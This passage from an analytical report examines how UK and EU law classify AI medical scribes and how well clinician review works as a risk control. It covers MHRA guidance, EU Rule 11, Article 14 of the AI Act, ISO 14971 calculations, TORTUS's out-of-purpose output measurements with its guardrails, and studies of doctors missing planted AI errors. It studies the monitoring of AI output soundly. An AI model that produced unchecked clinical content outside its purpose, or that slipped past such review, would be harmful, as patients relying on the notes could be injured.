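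It is less clear how much protection patients lost. Device manufacturers must monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA, and these duties do not apply to products outside device law. But manufacturers of Class I devices certify their own products. In the MHRA's AI Airlock scheme, companies test difficult regulatory questions with the agency. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* records its expert committee's observation that nobody verifies a Class I manufacturer's statement of intended purpose before the product goes on sale. Participants at one of the scheme's workshops also worried that companies were using self-certification as a mark of quality.

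The NHS has its own safety requirements, which apply whether or not a product is a medical device. In England, the standard DCB0129 requires suppliers of digital health products to verify that the products are safe, and DCB0160 requires the organisation using a product to keep a safety case and a log of hazards. The supplier registry also remains open, but NHS England checks only that suppliers have completed the required evidence. An English hospital therefore still receives safety documents for a scribe that is not a device, but the device regulator has no role in checking them.

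### Is summarising a medical judgement?

The Royal College of Physicians objected to the guidance soon after it appeared. It argued that scribes, which it called "inference machines", do more than transcribe because they identify, interpret and prioritise information and select what is important enough to include. It said that if a summary informs a diagnosis or treatment, the software is providing decision support "in all but name".

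The college also objected that similar products could have different legal status because of how companies market them, and that clinicians and NHS trusts would bear more responsibility for errors. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates were also dismayed. They said the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products that nobody has trained them to assess. They also pointed out that some scribes compress the audio before transcribing it and discard sound the software treats as inessential. Clinicians cannot tell from the transcript that a word was lost this way.

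In its guidance, the MHRA compares a scribe to software that reproduces a medical textbook in digital form. A doctor may use the book to diagnose a disease, but reproducing it is not a diagnostic act. The agency applies the same argument to software that summarises a meeting between clinical experts. The summary may be valuable for clinical decisions, but documenting the meeting does not "inherently have a medical intended purpose". Being used in a clinic or containing a language model is not enough to make a product a device.

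The agency had practical reasons as well. In a statement quoted by National Health Executive, it said that NHS organisations, suppliers and clinicians had asked which products count as medical devices, and that a clear answer would speed up the use of lower-risk tools and give clinicians more time with patients. Requiring registration for every product that writes summaries would also have brought many more products under regulation, and the makers of most of them would have certified their own products.

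The MHRA's reading of the statute is easier, but the college describes the software better, because summarising does involve judgement. When the scribe left out the patient's bleeding ulcer, it in effect treated the ulcer as unimportant, and a doctor who later relied on the note might prescribe an anti-inflammatory drug that could make her bleed again. The comparison with a textbook misses this, because a textbook gives every reader the same words and does not select facts about one patient. The comparison with a meeting summary is closer, but it assumes that choosing what to keep from a clinical discussion is only documentation, which the college disputes.

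However, British law defines a device by its intended purpose, and a product can involve a great deal of judgement without its maker intending it to diagnose or treat anyone. A medical secretary who condenses a dictated letter, for example, decides what matters without doing either. The college's argument is strongest as a case for changing the law, or for overseeing scribes in some other way. The college asked for continued oversight, systems to detect harm and a robust evaluation of benefits, none of which requires every scribe to be classed as a device.

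Proposed reforms may not cover these products. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that the MHRA set up, made its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to the government's press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission recommends staged authorisation for new AI models, continuous monitoring of AI-enabled medical devices and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. That monitoring would not cover a scribe that is not a medical device. The government has not yet formally responded.

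### When a scribe goes beyond its purpose

A legal test based on purpose works less well for language models, which can behave in ways their makers did not intend. TORTUS, a British company, measured how often this happened with its scribe for the NHS, which it had self-certified as a Class I device. It tested the software in the MHRA's Airlock scheme and described the results in its chapter of the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The chapter is the company's own work and not MHRA policy.

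TORTUS split each generated note into short passages and compared them with the transcript. It then gave every unsupported passage to a language model, GPT-5.2, along with the full note, the transcript and anything the clinician had typed in. It used the model to assess whether the passage would lead someone to make or change a diagnosis, would lead someone to start, stop or change a medicine, or could plausibly affect clinical decisions in any other way. If any passage met any of these criteria, TORTUS counted the whole note as having drifted from its purpose.

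The company also varied two safeguards. Its Shell looks for statements that the source doesn't support and removes or rewrites them. Its Context Guardrail screens text that clinicians type into the system for requests outside the system's purpose, such as a request for a treatment plan. TORTUS ran the comparisons on real consultations without affecting the notes that clinicians saw.

| Safeguards in use | Share of real notes with possible out-of-scope content |
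|---|---|
| Neither | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 30% |
| Shell only | 17% |
| Both | 20% |

The Shell accounted for the improvement. The Context Guardrail had no statistically significant effect on real notes, which TORTUS attributes to users rarely trying to push the system outside its purpose. The guardrail did help in simulated consultations, where the company deliberately inserted such requests.

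Most of the flagged content in the simulated notes fell under the third question, which is broad, so these figures do not mean that the scribe proposed a diagnosis in 39% of notes. With both safeguards on, the model flagged 0.3% of simulated notes for a possible effect on a diagnosis and 1% for a possible effect on a prescription. Two of the flagged passages were hallucinations in what looks like ordinary documentation. One recorded advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the clinician had never given. The other stated that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, which could lead a doctor away from the right lung disease.

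The proportion of affected text was also much smaller than the proportion of affected notes. Without safeguards, an average of 2.9% of the passages in a real note carried a risk of drift, compared with a little over 1% with both safeguards. A long note has many passages, so a low rate per passage can still affect a large share of notes.

Of the three mistakes in the invented consultation, the measure could catch only the sentence denying headaches and visual disturbance. It would miss the wrong steroid dose because that dose is also in the transcript, and the missing ulcer because an omission leaves no passage to test. A language model rather than a panel of doctors decided which passages mattered, and the test did not measure what clinicians would have corrected before signing. The result is best read as a rough count of drafts that contain at least one invented statement with possible clinical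 consequences.

A weakness of basing legal status on intended purpose is that the status does not reflect how often a product produces unintended outputs. The MHRA accepts that generative products sometimes work outside their purpose, whether or not the user prompts them to, and says that unintended outputs "do not inherently introduce new intended purposes". It expects manufacturers to design against such outputs, but sets no rate at which they would change a product's status. Two documentation scribes therefore have the same status if their makers describe them in the same way, even if invented clinical content appears in 39% of one scribe's notes and 20% of the other's.

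The rule is reasonable because a fault is not normally evidence of what a maker intended, and if every hallucinated diagnosis turned a scribe into a diagnostic device, no manufacturer could know its product's status from one day to the next. But faults of this kind are a foreseeable part of how language models work, and TORTUS itself concluded that classification based only on intended purpose "may be insufficient" for such software. It also observed that detecting these departures from intended purpose currently depends largely on compulsory review by users. The law treats the scribe as a documentation tool because of its stated purpose. A clinician who reviews the drafts often keeps it to that purpose, but how well she does so does not affect its legal status.

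### Risk class in Britain

If a scribe is a device, clinician review does not determine its risk class. British rules put a diagnostic device in Class IIa or higher if it allows "direct diagnosis". The MHRA says software does this if it provides a diagnosis by itself, if it provides decisive information for making one, or if its maker claims it can perform or support a clinician's diagnostic tasks. Most other software falls into Class I.

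The last of these conditions undermines the idea that supervised software belongs in a lower class. A manufacturer that advertises its product as an assistant to doctors making diagnoses implies that the doctor remains in charge, but it also makes the kind of claim that leads to Class IIa.

The MHRA leaves manufacturers a little room to argue that their software's information is not decisive because a clinician has to weigh it, but it also gives an example that weakens this argument. Software that estimates the probability of a disease from a consultation should be in Class IIa if its manufacturer intends people to rely on the estimate when choosing treatment. Clinician review does not rule out such reliance, because a doctor who reads the estimate, agrees with it and prescribes accordingly has both reviewed it and relied on it.

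The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports that participants found the existing rules unclear on whether telling someone that they are anaemic, as opposed to low in iron, amounts to a direct diagnosis. They tended to see "You have this disease" as medical advice, but not "You may have this disease". A company could change one phrase to the other without changing the information or how carefully anyone checks it. When participants assessed complete products instead of isolated wording, their judgements depended much more on what the product did.

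TORTUS now advertises itself as the first scribe certified in Class IIa, so an independent body has examined it. In *first AVT certified UKCA Class IIa*, the company also promises that notes enter the record "Clinician-approved, always". Users already had to review every note when the product was in Class I, so the review requirement stayed the same when the product moved to a higher class.

### The European Union and the doctor who decides

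In December 2017, the EU's highest court considered software that advises doctors, in a case brought by Snitem, a French trade association for medical technology, and the manufacturer Philips. Philips sold software that helped doctors prescribe in intensive care and anaesthesia. France required prescribing software to have a national certificate, and Snitem and Philips argued that this was unlawful for a product that already carried the European mark for medical devices. The court therefore had to decide whether the software was a medical device.

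The court held that a software function is a medical device if it uses an individual patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses, even if the software does not act on the body. Software that only archives, collects or transmits data is not a device. The court also accepted that when a product contains both kinds of function, only the medical part needs the CE mark.

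Doctors using the Philips software made every final prescribing decision and could override its warnings about drug interactions. Medical device law still covered the function because its purpose was to analyse an individual patient's data and help with that patient's treatment. The ruling is strong authority against the argument that software escapes regulation because it only advises. It also suggests a better dividing line than the MHRA's comparison with a textbook, since a textbook contains nothing about the individual patient.

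The ruling does not settle the status of a plain scribe. A consultation summary uses data about one patient, but its maker can say that its purpose is to record her care, not to guide it. Under MDCG 2019-11, the software guidance from the EU's coordination group of national device authorities, revised in June 2025, software that only stores, communicates or performs a simple search of data is not a device. Software that creates or modifies medical information can be one if it does so for a medical purpose. A generated summary is plainly more than storage, so a manufacturer in the EU cannot rely on that first exclusion and has to argue about purpose, as it would in Britain. A national authority that agreed with the Royal College of Physicians that summarising involves judgement would have some basis for calling the scribe a device.

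### Why Rule 11 gives no automatic discount

The two systems differ more once a product is a device. Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation places software intended to provide "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes" in Class IIa by default. The software moves to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to Class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. A separate part of the rule covers software for monitoring the body, and all other software is in Class I.

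Rule 11 is written for software whose information somebody will use to make a decision. A clinician who considers a suggested diagnosis before acting on it is the ordinary case, so her review does not take the software outside the rule. The class then depends on how much harm the decision could do, not on how likely she is to notice that the information is wrong.

The coordination group's guidance distinguishes between degrees of influence. Its scheme, taken from an international forum of regulators, combines the importance of the software's information with the seriousness of the patient's situation.

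| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

A manufacturer can lower a product's risk class by giving the clinician a larger role. In a critical situation, software that only informs the clinician is two classes below software that makes the diagnosis. But the reduction depends on how important the manufacturer intends the information to be, and an instruction to review a diagnosis does not turn it into background information. Every product in the table is Class IIa or higher, so it needs an independent assessment before sale.

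Suppose the scribe used for the patient with aching shoulders had a feature that warned of an arterial disease that could blind her. A promise by the GP to read every warning would not change the feature's risk class. Because blindness is irreversible, a strict reading of the EU's Rule 11 points to Class III, though the table might support Class IIb if the warning only helped the GP decide what to do next. In Britain, the feature would probably be in Class IIa, and Class I seems hard to justify anywhere.

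### The proposed new rule

Software companies have long complained that Rule 11 leaves very little in Class I and puts modest-risk products through a slow and expensive assessment. They are right that the rule is broad. Almost any medical information can contribute to a decision, and the lowest row of the table treats a suggestion about a minor complaint the same whether it makes the diagnosis or only adds to what the doctor knows.

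In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device regulations. It would rewrite Rule 11 to tie a product's class more closely to the seriousness of the patient's condition, and would open the lower classes to more software. The industry had asked for relief of this kind. The existing Rule 11 applies until the European Parliament and the Council agree on a replacement.

A rule based on the seriousness of possible harm would still not lower a product's class because a clinician reviews its output. Software that suggests treatments for a mild rash would be in a low class because a mistake would do little harm, and software that suggests treatments for sepsis would be in a high class even if two consultants checked each suggestion. But the change would let more products reach the market on the manufacturer's own declaration, so fewer manufacturers would have to show an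 outside assessor why they believed clinicians would catch the software's errors.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the only law in Britain or the EU that makes human oversight a design requirement. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The developer must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or identify measures for the organisation using it to put in place. These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

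Under the article, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output when they need to. The Act also mentions automation bias by name and requires that they be able to "remain aware" of it, particularly with systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. A scribe that suggests diagnoses fits that description well.

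Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires more than an instruction telling doctors to check everything. A developer has to consider whether the screen, explanations and controls make checking possible. But users who know about automation bias can still be subject to it, and Article 14 doesn't set a rate at which they must detect errors. A company could train its users about automation bias, give them a clear button for rejecting suggestions, and still not know how many wrong suggestions they accept.

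Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and a medical device that is itself an AI system counts as high-risk under the Act only if device law requires an independent assessment. In practice, this includes software in Class IIa and above but excludes most Class I software and any scribe that is not a device. Human review can affect classification under the Act's separate list of high-risk uses outside product law, where a system that only prepares material for a human assessment is sometimes not classed as high-risk. That exception does not apply to AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device.

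The makers that rely most heavily on clinician review use it to keep their products out of device law or in its lowest risk class. Article 14 does not require anyone to design these products so that the review is effective.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply to any medical device. The original Act set 2 August 2027 as the start date for AI in regulated products. The AI omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

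The Commission's device proposal of December 2025 could exempt medical devices from the direct application of the AI Act's high-risk requirements, which could matter more than the delay. The proposal would move the device regulations to a different section of the Act's annex, and the Commission would have to bring comparable requirements into device law. If the Parliament and the Council accept that change, a manufacturer's oversight duties would come from future device rules instead of Article 14. The proposed Rule 11 would have a similar effect for any product that it moved down to Class I, because the product would no longer need the independent assessment that makes it high-risk under the Act.

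## What must review achieve to count as a risk control?

Clinician review counts as a risk control if it lowers the probability of harm by as much as the manufacturer claims in its risk file. In that file, the manufacturer must name each hazard, choose a control and check that the control works. A product's legal status and risk class do not show whether review achieves the claimed reduction.

### How a risk file works

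Device manufacturers usually prepare this file under ISO 14971, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm (ISO, 2019). A hazardous situation exposes people to the hazard, and harm is the injury or damage that may follow. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. Companies can also apply the standard to products that are not legally devices, so the maker of a purely administrative scribe could use it.

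In the invented consultation about aching shoulders, one hazard is the wrong steroid dose in the note. The speech recogniser turns fifteen milligrams into fifty, the GP signs the draft, and a colleague later renews the prescription from the note. This puts the patient in a hazardous situation. She once had a bleeding ulcer, so the harm could be another bleed. The manufacturer has to consider such sequences of events because the same hazard can lead to different harms, or to none if a pharmacist queries the dose.

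It can help to split the probability of harm in two, as van Vroonhoven explains in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, a white paper by the convener of the standard's working group:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Review reduces P1, since a GP who corrects an overdose keeps it out of the record. If she misses it, her review reduces neither the probability that it injures the patient nor the severity of the injury.

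The manufacturer compares each risk with criteria it set in advance. If the risk is too high, it must add a control, then verify separately that the control is in place and that it is effective. It then estimates the remaining, or residual, risk. If that is still too high and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer can weigh the risk against the product's benefits. If the benefits do not outweigh the risk, it has to change the product, narrow the product's intended use or abandon the product.

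ISO 14971 does not specify acceptable levels of risk, so it sets no threshold that clinician review must meet. A manufacturer can test whether it relies on review by estimating the residual risk as if nobody read the drafts. If that risk is acceptable, the manufacturer does not need to count review as a risk control. Otherwise, the product's safety depends on how many errors clinicians catch.

Manufacturers don't have to express any of this in numbers. Van Vroonhoven accepts qualitative estimates, such as that a clinician is "likely" to notice a wrong dose. But manufacturers still have to verify that the control is effective, and they can hardly do that without deciding what detection rate counts as "likely".

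Van Vroonhoven's white paper discourages manufacturers from estimating the theoretical risk of a device without a control that is always part of its design. This advice could mislead the maker of a scribe. A company whose software always requires a signature might record only the risk after review, even though the doctor's attention is not part of the design. Without the error rate before review, nobody can tell how much the company is relying on the doctor to catch errors.

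Manufacturers of generative devices also have less guidance than other AI companies. In June 2026, ISO published a technical specification on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, but it excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI (ISO, 2026). In the introduction to the final draft, ISO (2026) described human oversight as "critical" for the safe use of devices that can act with little user involvement. Manufacturers of generative devices have to work out for themselves how to show that this oversight is effective.

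### Where review belongs among the controls

ISO 14971 ranks risk controls in order of preference, and Annex I of the EU's Medical Device Regulation makes the same order a legal requirement. The last column below applies each type of control to the wrong steroid dose.

| ISO 14971 | Annex I of the EU regulation | Possible control for the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inherently safe design and manufacture | Eliminate or reduce the risk as far as possible through design and manufacture | The software copies the dose from the prescription and never from the audio |
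| 2. Protective measures | Protect against risks that remain, with alarms if necessary | The software holds back the note if its dose differs from the prescription |
| 3. Information for safety | Give warnings, precautions and, where appropriate, training | The manual tells the GP to check every dose |

An instruction to check the draft belongs in the last row, where Van Vroonhoven puts warnings and instructions for use. Van Vroonhoven also describes user training as a way of providing the same kind of information. A banner warning that AI can make mistakes is no stronger a control than the manual. The MHRA also ranks warnings last. It calls hallucination a well-known behaviour of generative AI and expects manufacturers to mitigate the risks from it.

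Software can also enforce a step, for example by blocking a note from being saved until someone approves it. The MHRA's examples include scribes whose drafts a clinician reviews, but the guidance does not say whether the software must block unapproved notes. Such a block could reasonably go in the second row, as a protective measure against drafts entering the record without anyone's approval.

The software can require a clinician to click to sign a note, but it can't make them read it. A tester can verify in a few minutes that the signing step is implemented by confirming that the software won't file an unsigned note. To verify that the step is effective against wrong doses, someone has to give clinicians notes containing wrong doses and count how many of those doses they correct.

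Alarms count as protective measures even though they also depend on people to respond, so reliance on a human does not by itself put a control in the last row. But an alarm sounds when the equipment detects a problem, while an approval button looks the same whether the note is correct or dangerous. If the software highlighted "No headache or visual disturbance" because nobody had mentioned either symptom, the highlight would work much more like an alarm. A bare approval button deserves credit for stopping unsigned notes, but crediting it with stopping wrong ones requires evidence that the people who press it catch the errors.

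The manufacturer also has to plan for clinicians who sign without reading. ISO's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse covers unintended use, including by professionals, that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". The related usability standard gives some support to a company that blames the doctor for ignoring the instruction to check, because it lists intentional disregard of safety information as abnormal use, beyond what a manufacturer can reasonably control through the user interface. But van Vroonhoven treats some abnormal use as foreseeable, and signing a note unread in a late-running clinic is easy to foresee. If a GP reads the note but overlooks the dose, the usability standard classes that as a use error, which is part of normal use.

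### Calculating the errors that remain

If each note contains at most one error, the basic calculation is short:

residual error rate = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The following figures are illustrative. A practice generates 10,000 notes with one model and later switches to a better one. The last column shows what the manufacturer would have predicted for the better model if its risk file had assumed clinicians would catch 90% of errors.

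| | First model | Better model | Better model, as credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate before review | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Errors in 10,000 drafts | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Errors caught | 100 | 5 | 45 |
| Errors remaining | 100 | 45 | 5 |

The better model leaves fewer than half as many errors in the record, even though clinicians have become much worse at finding them. The 10,000 reviews stopped 100 errors with the first model and five with the second, so almost all the improvement came from the software. A practice that looked only at the final notes might conclude that its review process was working well. Detection could plausibly fall this much, since a reviewer would meet an error once in 200 notes instead of once in 50, and the errors the better model still makes might be harder to spot.

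The prediction in the risk file is wrong by a factor of nine, because 45 errors remain instead of five. The size of this mistake does not depend on the error rate, which cancels out:

actual errors ÷ predicted errors = (1 − actual detection rate) ÷ (1 − credited detection rate)

When a manufacturer claims a high detection rate, even a small shortfall can therefore multiply the number of errors that get through. If the manufacturer credits review with 99% detection and clinicians achieve 95%, five times as many errors get through as it predicted. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. If a manufacturer credited review with 90% detection and clinicians achieved 30%, seven times as many errors would get through as it predicted.

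The formula leaves out errors that reviewers introduce, although ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to check whether a control creates new risks. Suppose clinicians reviewing the better model's drafts introduce an error into one of every 2,000 correct notes. There are 9,950 correct notes, so they add about five errors, which cancels out the five they caught.

It also treats all errors alike. A misspelt street name and a steroid dose more than three times too high each count as one. To estimate harm, the manufacturer has to do the calculation separately for each type of error and weight the result:

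expected harm = sum over error types of [error rate × (1 − detection rate) × probability of harm × severity]

Suppose that 180 of the first model's 200 errors are trivial and 20 could seriously injure someone. One group of reviewers catches 98 trivial errors and 2 serious ones. Another catches 80 trivial errors and all 20 serious ones. Both groups detect 50% of the errors, but the first leaves 18 serious errors in the record and the second leaves none.

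Weighting errors by harm could also reverse the comparison between the two models. If the better model eliminated mostly spelling mistakes and still got doses wrong, its 45 remaining errors could do more harm than the 100 left by the first. An overall detection rate is therefore not enough to support a claim about a particular hazard, such as wrong doses.

### When clinician and model fail on the same cases

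The formula is always correct if the detection rate is measured on the software's own errors. A figure that manufacturers may find more convenient, such as clinicians' general accuracy, works only if clinicians' mistakes are independent of the model's, so that clinicians are no more likely to err on the cases the model gets wrong.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) applies this reasoning to a human and an AI system that both look for hazards. A hazard gets through only if both miss it, so even a mediocre second checker can help a great deal if its errors are only weakly correlated with the first checker's. In the paper's example, a person finds 80% of hazards and an AI assistant finds 70%. If their misses are independent, both will miss 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3). But with the same two detection rates, the share missed by both could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, and at 20%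 the assistant adds nothing.

Safety engineers have seen assumptions of independence fail before. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program each went through a million tests. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A 1985 paper had already given a reason to expect this: some inputs are hard even for programs with different designs. Amoei and colleagues add that language models learn largely from human-written text, so they may absorb the habits of thought that mislead clinicians.

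The false line about headaches could be a shared error of this kind. The GP usually asks about headaches, and the same routine that led the model to write the line could lead her to believe that she asked this time. The wrong dose is different because she chose fifteen milligrams herself, and her memory of that choice does not depend on the speech recogniser. A single figure for the clinician's reliability would hide this difference.

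Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure the overlap before they adopt a model for diagnosis or treatment advice. Clinicians first record their own diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same cases, scores both against an agreed reference, and counts the cases where both were right, only one was wrong, or both were wrong. The paper reports no measurements, and its authors know of no hospital that has published all four counts for its own cases. It offers a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases:

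| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases per 1,000. Both are actually wrong in 15 per 1,000, which is 2.1 times as many. A manufacturer that used the clinicians' overall accuracy of 90.5% as its detection rate would expect seven of the model's 75 errors to go undetected. But when the model is wrong, the clinicians' own answers are right only 80% of the time.

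Real data on diagnosis also suggest that doctors tend to miss the cases that models miss. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors with five language models on 2,133 written cases. Individual doctors listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model had missed. For the most accurate model, these figures imply that doctor and model missed the same cases about 24% of the time, compared with about 17% if their errors were independent.

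Zöller and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion, which their data also support. Doctors and models seldom gave the same wrong diagnosis, and combining their answers was more accurate than using either alone. When a method counts votes, the correct answer can still win if the wrong answers are scattered. This helps a reviewer less, because she needs to know the right answer to catch the model's mistake. The study used models that are now old, and the platform may have chosen cases for their educational interest. It also tested diagnosis, so its percentages don't transfer to checking a note against a conversation.

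The doctors in that study worked without seeing the models' answers, whereas a reviewer starts from the draft. Seeing another's answer can destroy a judge's independence. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) reported a randomised trial in which 70 doctors worked through cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The researchers told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but saw signs that it was not doing so. In 58 sampled cases from the trial, according to Amoei and colleagues, the model repeated all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. In draft review, the model's answer would influence the clinician instead, so Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians using the software.

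Showing that a clinician's and a model's errors are independent requires a very large audit. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a hospital reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected under independence. With their example error rates, a clinician and model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The smaller audit contains so few shared errors that chance alone could explain a large excess.

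### How many errors reviewers would have to catch

A manufacturer can avoid assuming independence by measuring detection directly. It inserts known errors, called seeded errors, into drafts and counts how many the reviewers correct. If the seeded errors resemble the ones the software makes, the manufacturer can use the result in the formula without adjustment.

Suppose that a manufacturer wants to support a detection rate above 95% with 95% confidence. If the true rate were exactly 95%, reviewers would catch all of n independent errors with probability 0.95ⁿ. The manufacturer needs enough errors to push that probability below 5%:

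0.95ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

The test therefore needs at least 59 seeded errors if reviewers catch every one, and considerably more if they miss one.

| Detection rate to support, with 95% confidence | Seeded errors needed if reviewers miss none | Seeded errors needed if reviewers miss one |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

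These are small numbers for a company whose product writes thousands of notes a day, so cost is a poor reason to leave the figure unmeasured. But the test is strict enough that reviewers with a true detection rate of 98% would catch all 59 errors only about 30% of the time. A manufacturer that expects to pass should therefore plan for a larger sample and allow a few misses.

Waiting for natural errors would take much longer. At an error rate of 0.5%, a manufacturer would need about 11,800 notes to collect 59 errors, and someone would have to find them by a more reliable method than the review under test.

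The calculation also assumes that each seeded error is a separate trial with the same chance of detection. If one meticulous GP caught 59 wrong doses, the manufacturer could make a claim about how well that GP detects wrong doses, but not about whether her colleagues would notice a missing ulcer. To claim more than 95% detection separately for wrong doses, omissions and invented statements, the manufacturer would need at least 59 of each, or 177 in total, spread across the kinds of clinicians who will use the product.

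## How many errors do clinicians catch in generated drafts?

In the clearest experiment so far, doctors caught about a third of the serious errors in drafted replies to patients. Few other experiments have measured a detection rate. Most measured something related, such as how accurately doctors diagnosed after seeing wrong advice, or how many errors remained in signed reports. No published experiment appears to have measured detection by planting errors in scribe notes or discharge summaries.

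### Replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) reported the experiment in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area, according to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician worked through 18 messages like those patients send through an online portal. Every message came with a generated reply, which the physician could edit before "sending" it to a fictitious patient. Four of the replies contained planted errors.

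Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One reply had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

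Four of the 18 drafts contained errors. Epocrates reports that, for each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with it adequately. The average physician missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts. Only one physician corrected all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one erroneous reply. Review lowered the share of erroneous replies from 22% to about 15%.

Some of the physicians who missed an error had edited the draft. Between 35% and 45% of physicians (seven to nine) sent each erroneous draft unchanged, but at least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have edited the text and left the error in. A hospital that treats an edit as proof of careful review would have counted these reviews as successes.

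In a survey after the task, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trustworthy, 75% safe to use and 70% accurate. At least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had sent an error, since 19 of the 20 physicians had done so. The high ratings are understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts were sound and a doctor who doesn't notice an error has no reason to complain about it. A hospital therefore cannot use its doctors' satisfaction as evidence that they are catching errors.

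With only 20 physicians, the estimate for any single error is imprecise. Five physicians caught the ketoacidosis error, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 47%. For an error that seven caught, the interval is about 18% to 57%. Both intervals are far below the 90% that a manufacturer might assume, but the experiment tested only four errors, a small sample of what a model can get wrong. It also had no group of physicians who wrote their own replies, so nobody knows how many of the 20 would have recognised the ketoacidosis without a draft suggesting a stomach virus.

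Most studies of drafted replies have not measured how many errors clinicians catch. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 23 studies, in which researchers typically asked experts to rate drafts on qualities such as accuracy and empathy, or counted how often clinicians used them. In one of these studies, radiation oncologists assessed GPT-4's replies to 100 hypothetical messages, and about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. That figure measures the risk before review, so it does not show how many of the dangerous drafts a busy oncologist would have stopped.

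### Diagnostic advice

Studies of diagnostic advice test whether doctors still reach the right answer when the advice is wrong. Qazi and colleagues did this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations were error-free for half of the physicians. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six.

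Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the group with sound advice and 73.3% in the group with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participating physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

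These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group received error-free recommendations in half of its cases. If those physicians did as well as the first group on these three cases, they ranked the correct diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with flawed recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some who avoided an error may never have seen it, and the 62% is not a detection rate.

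The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so it shows only that wrong advice is worse than right advice, not that it is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation in which incorrect recommendations lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below a no-AI baseline. The review does not specify the kind of AI, so the result may not apply to language models.

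Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, appraised nine studies of AI-supported diagnosis, including a trial of physicians trained in AI literacy. He concluded that the evidence of harm came from single studies or weak designs and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. He also reports a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Doctors have followed bad advice in other experiments, but simple deference is unlikely to explain this result, because physicians who accepted whatever the model wrote would have scored much higher.

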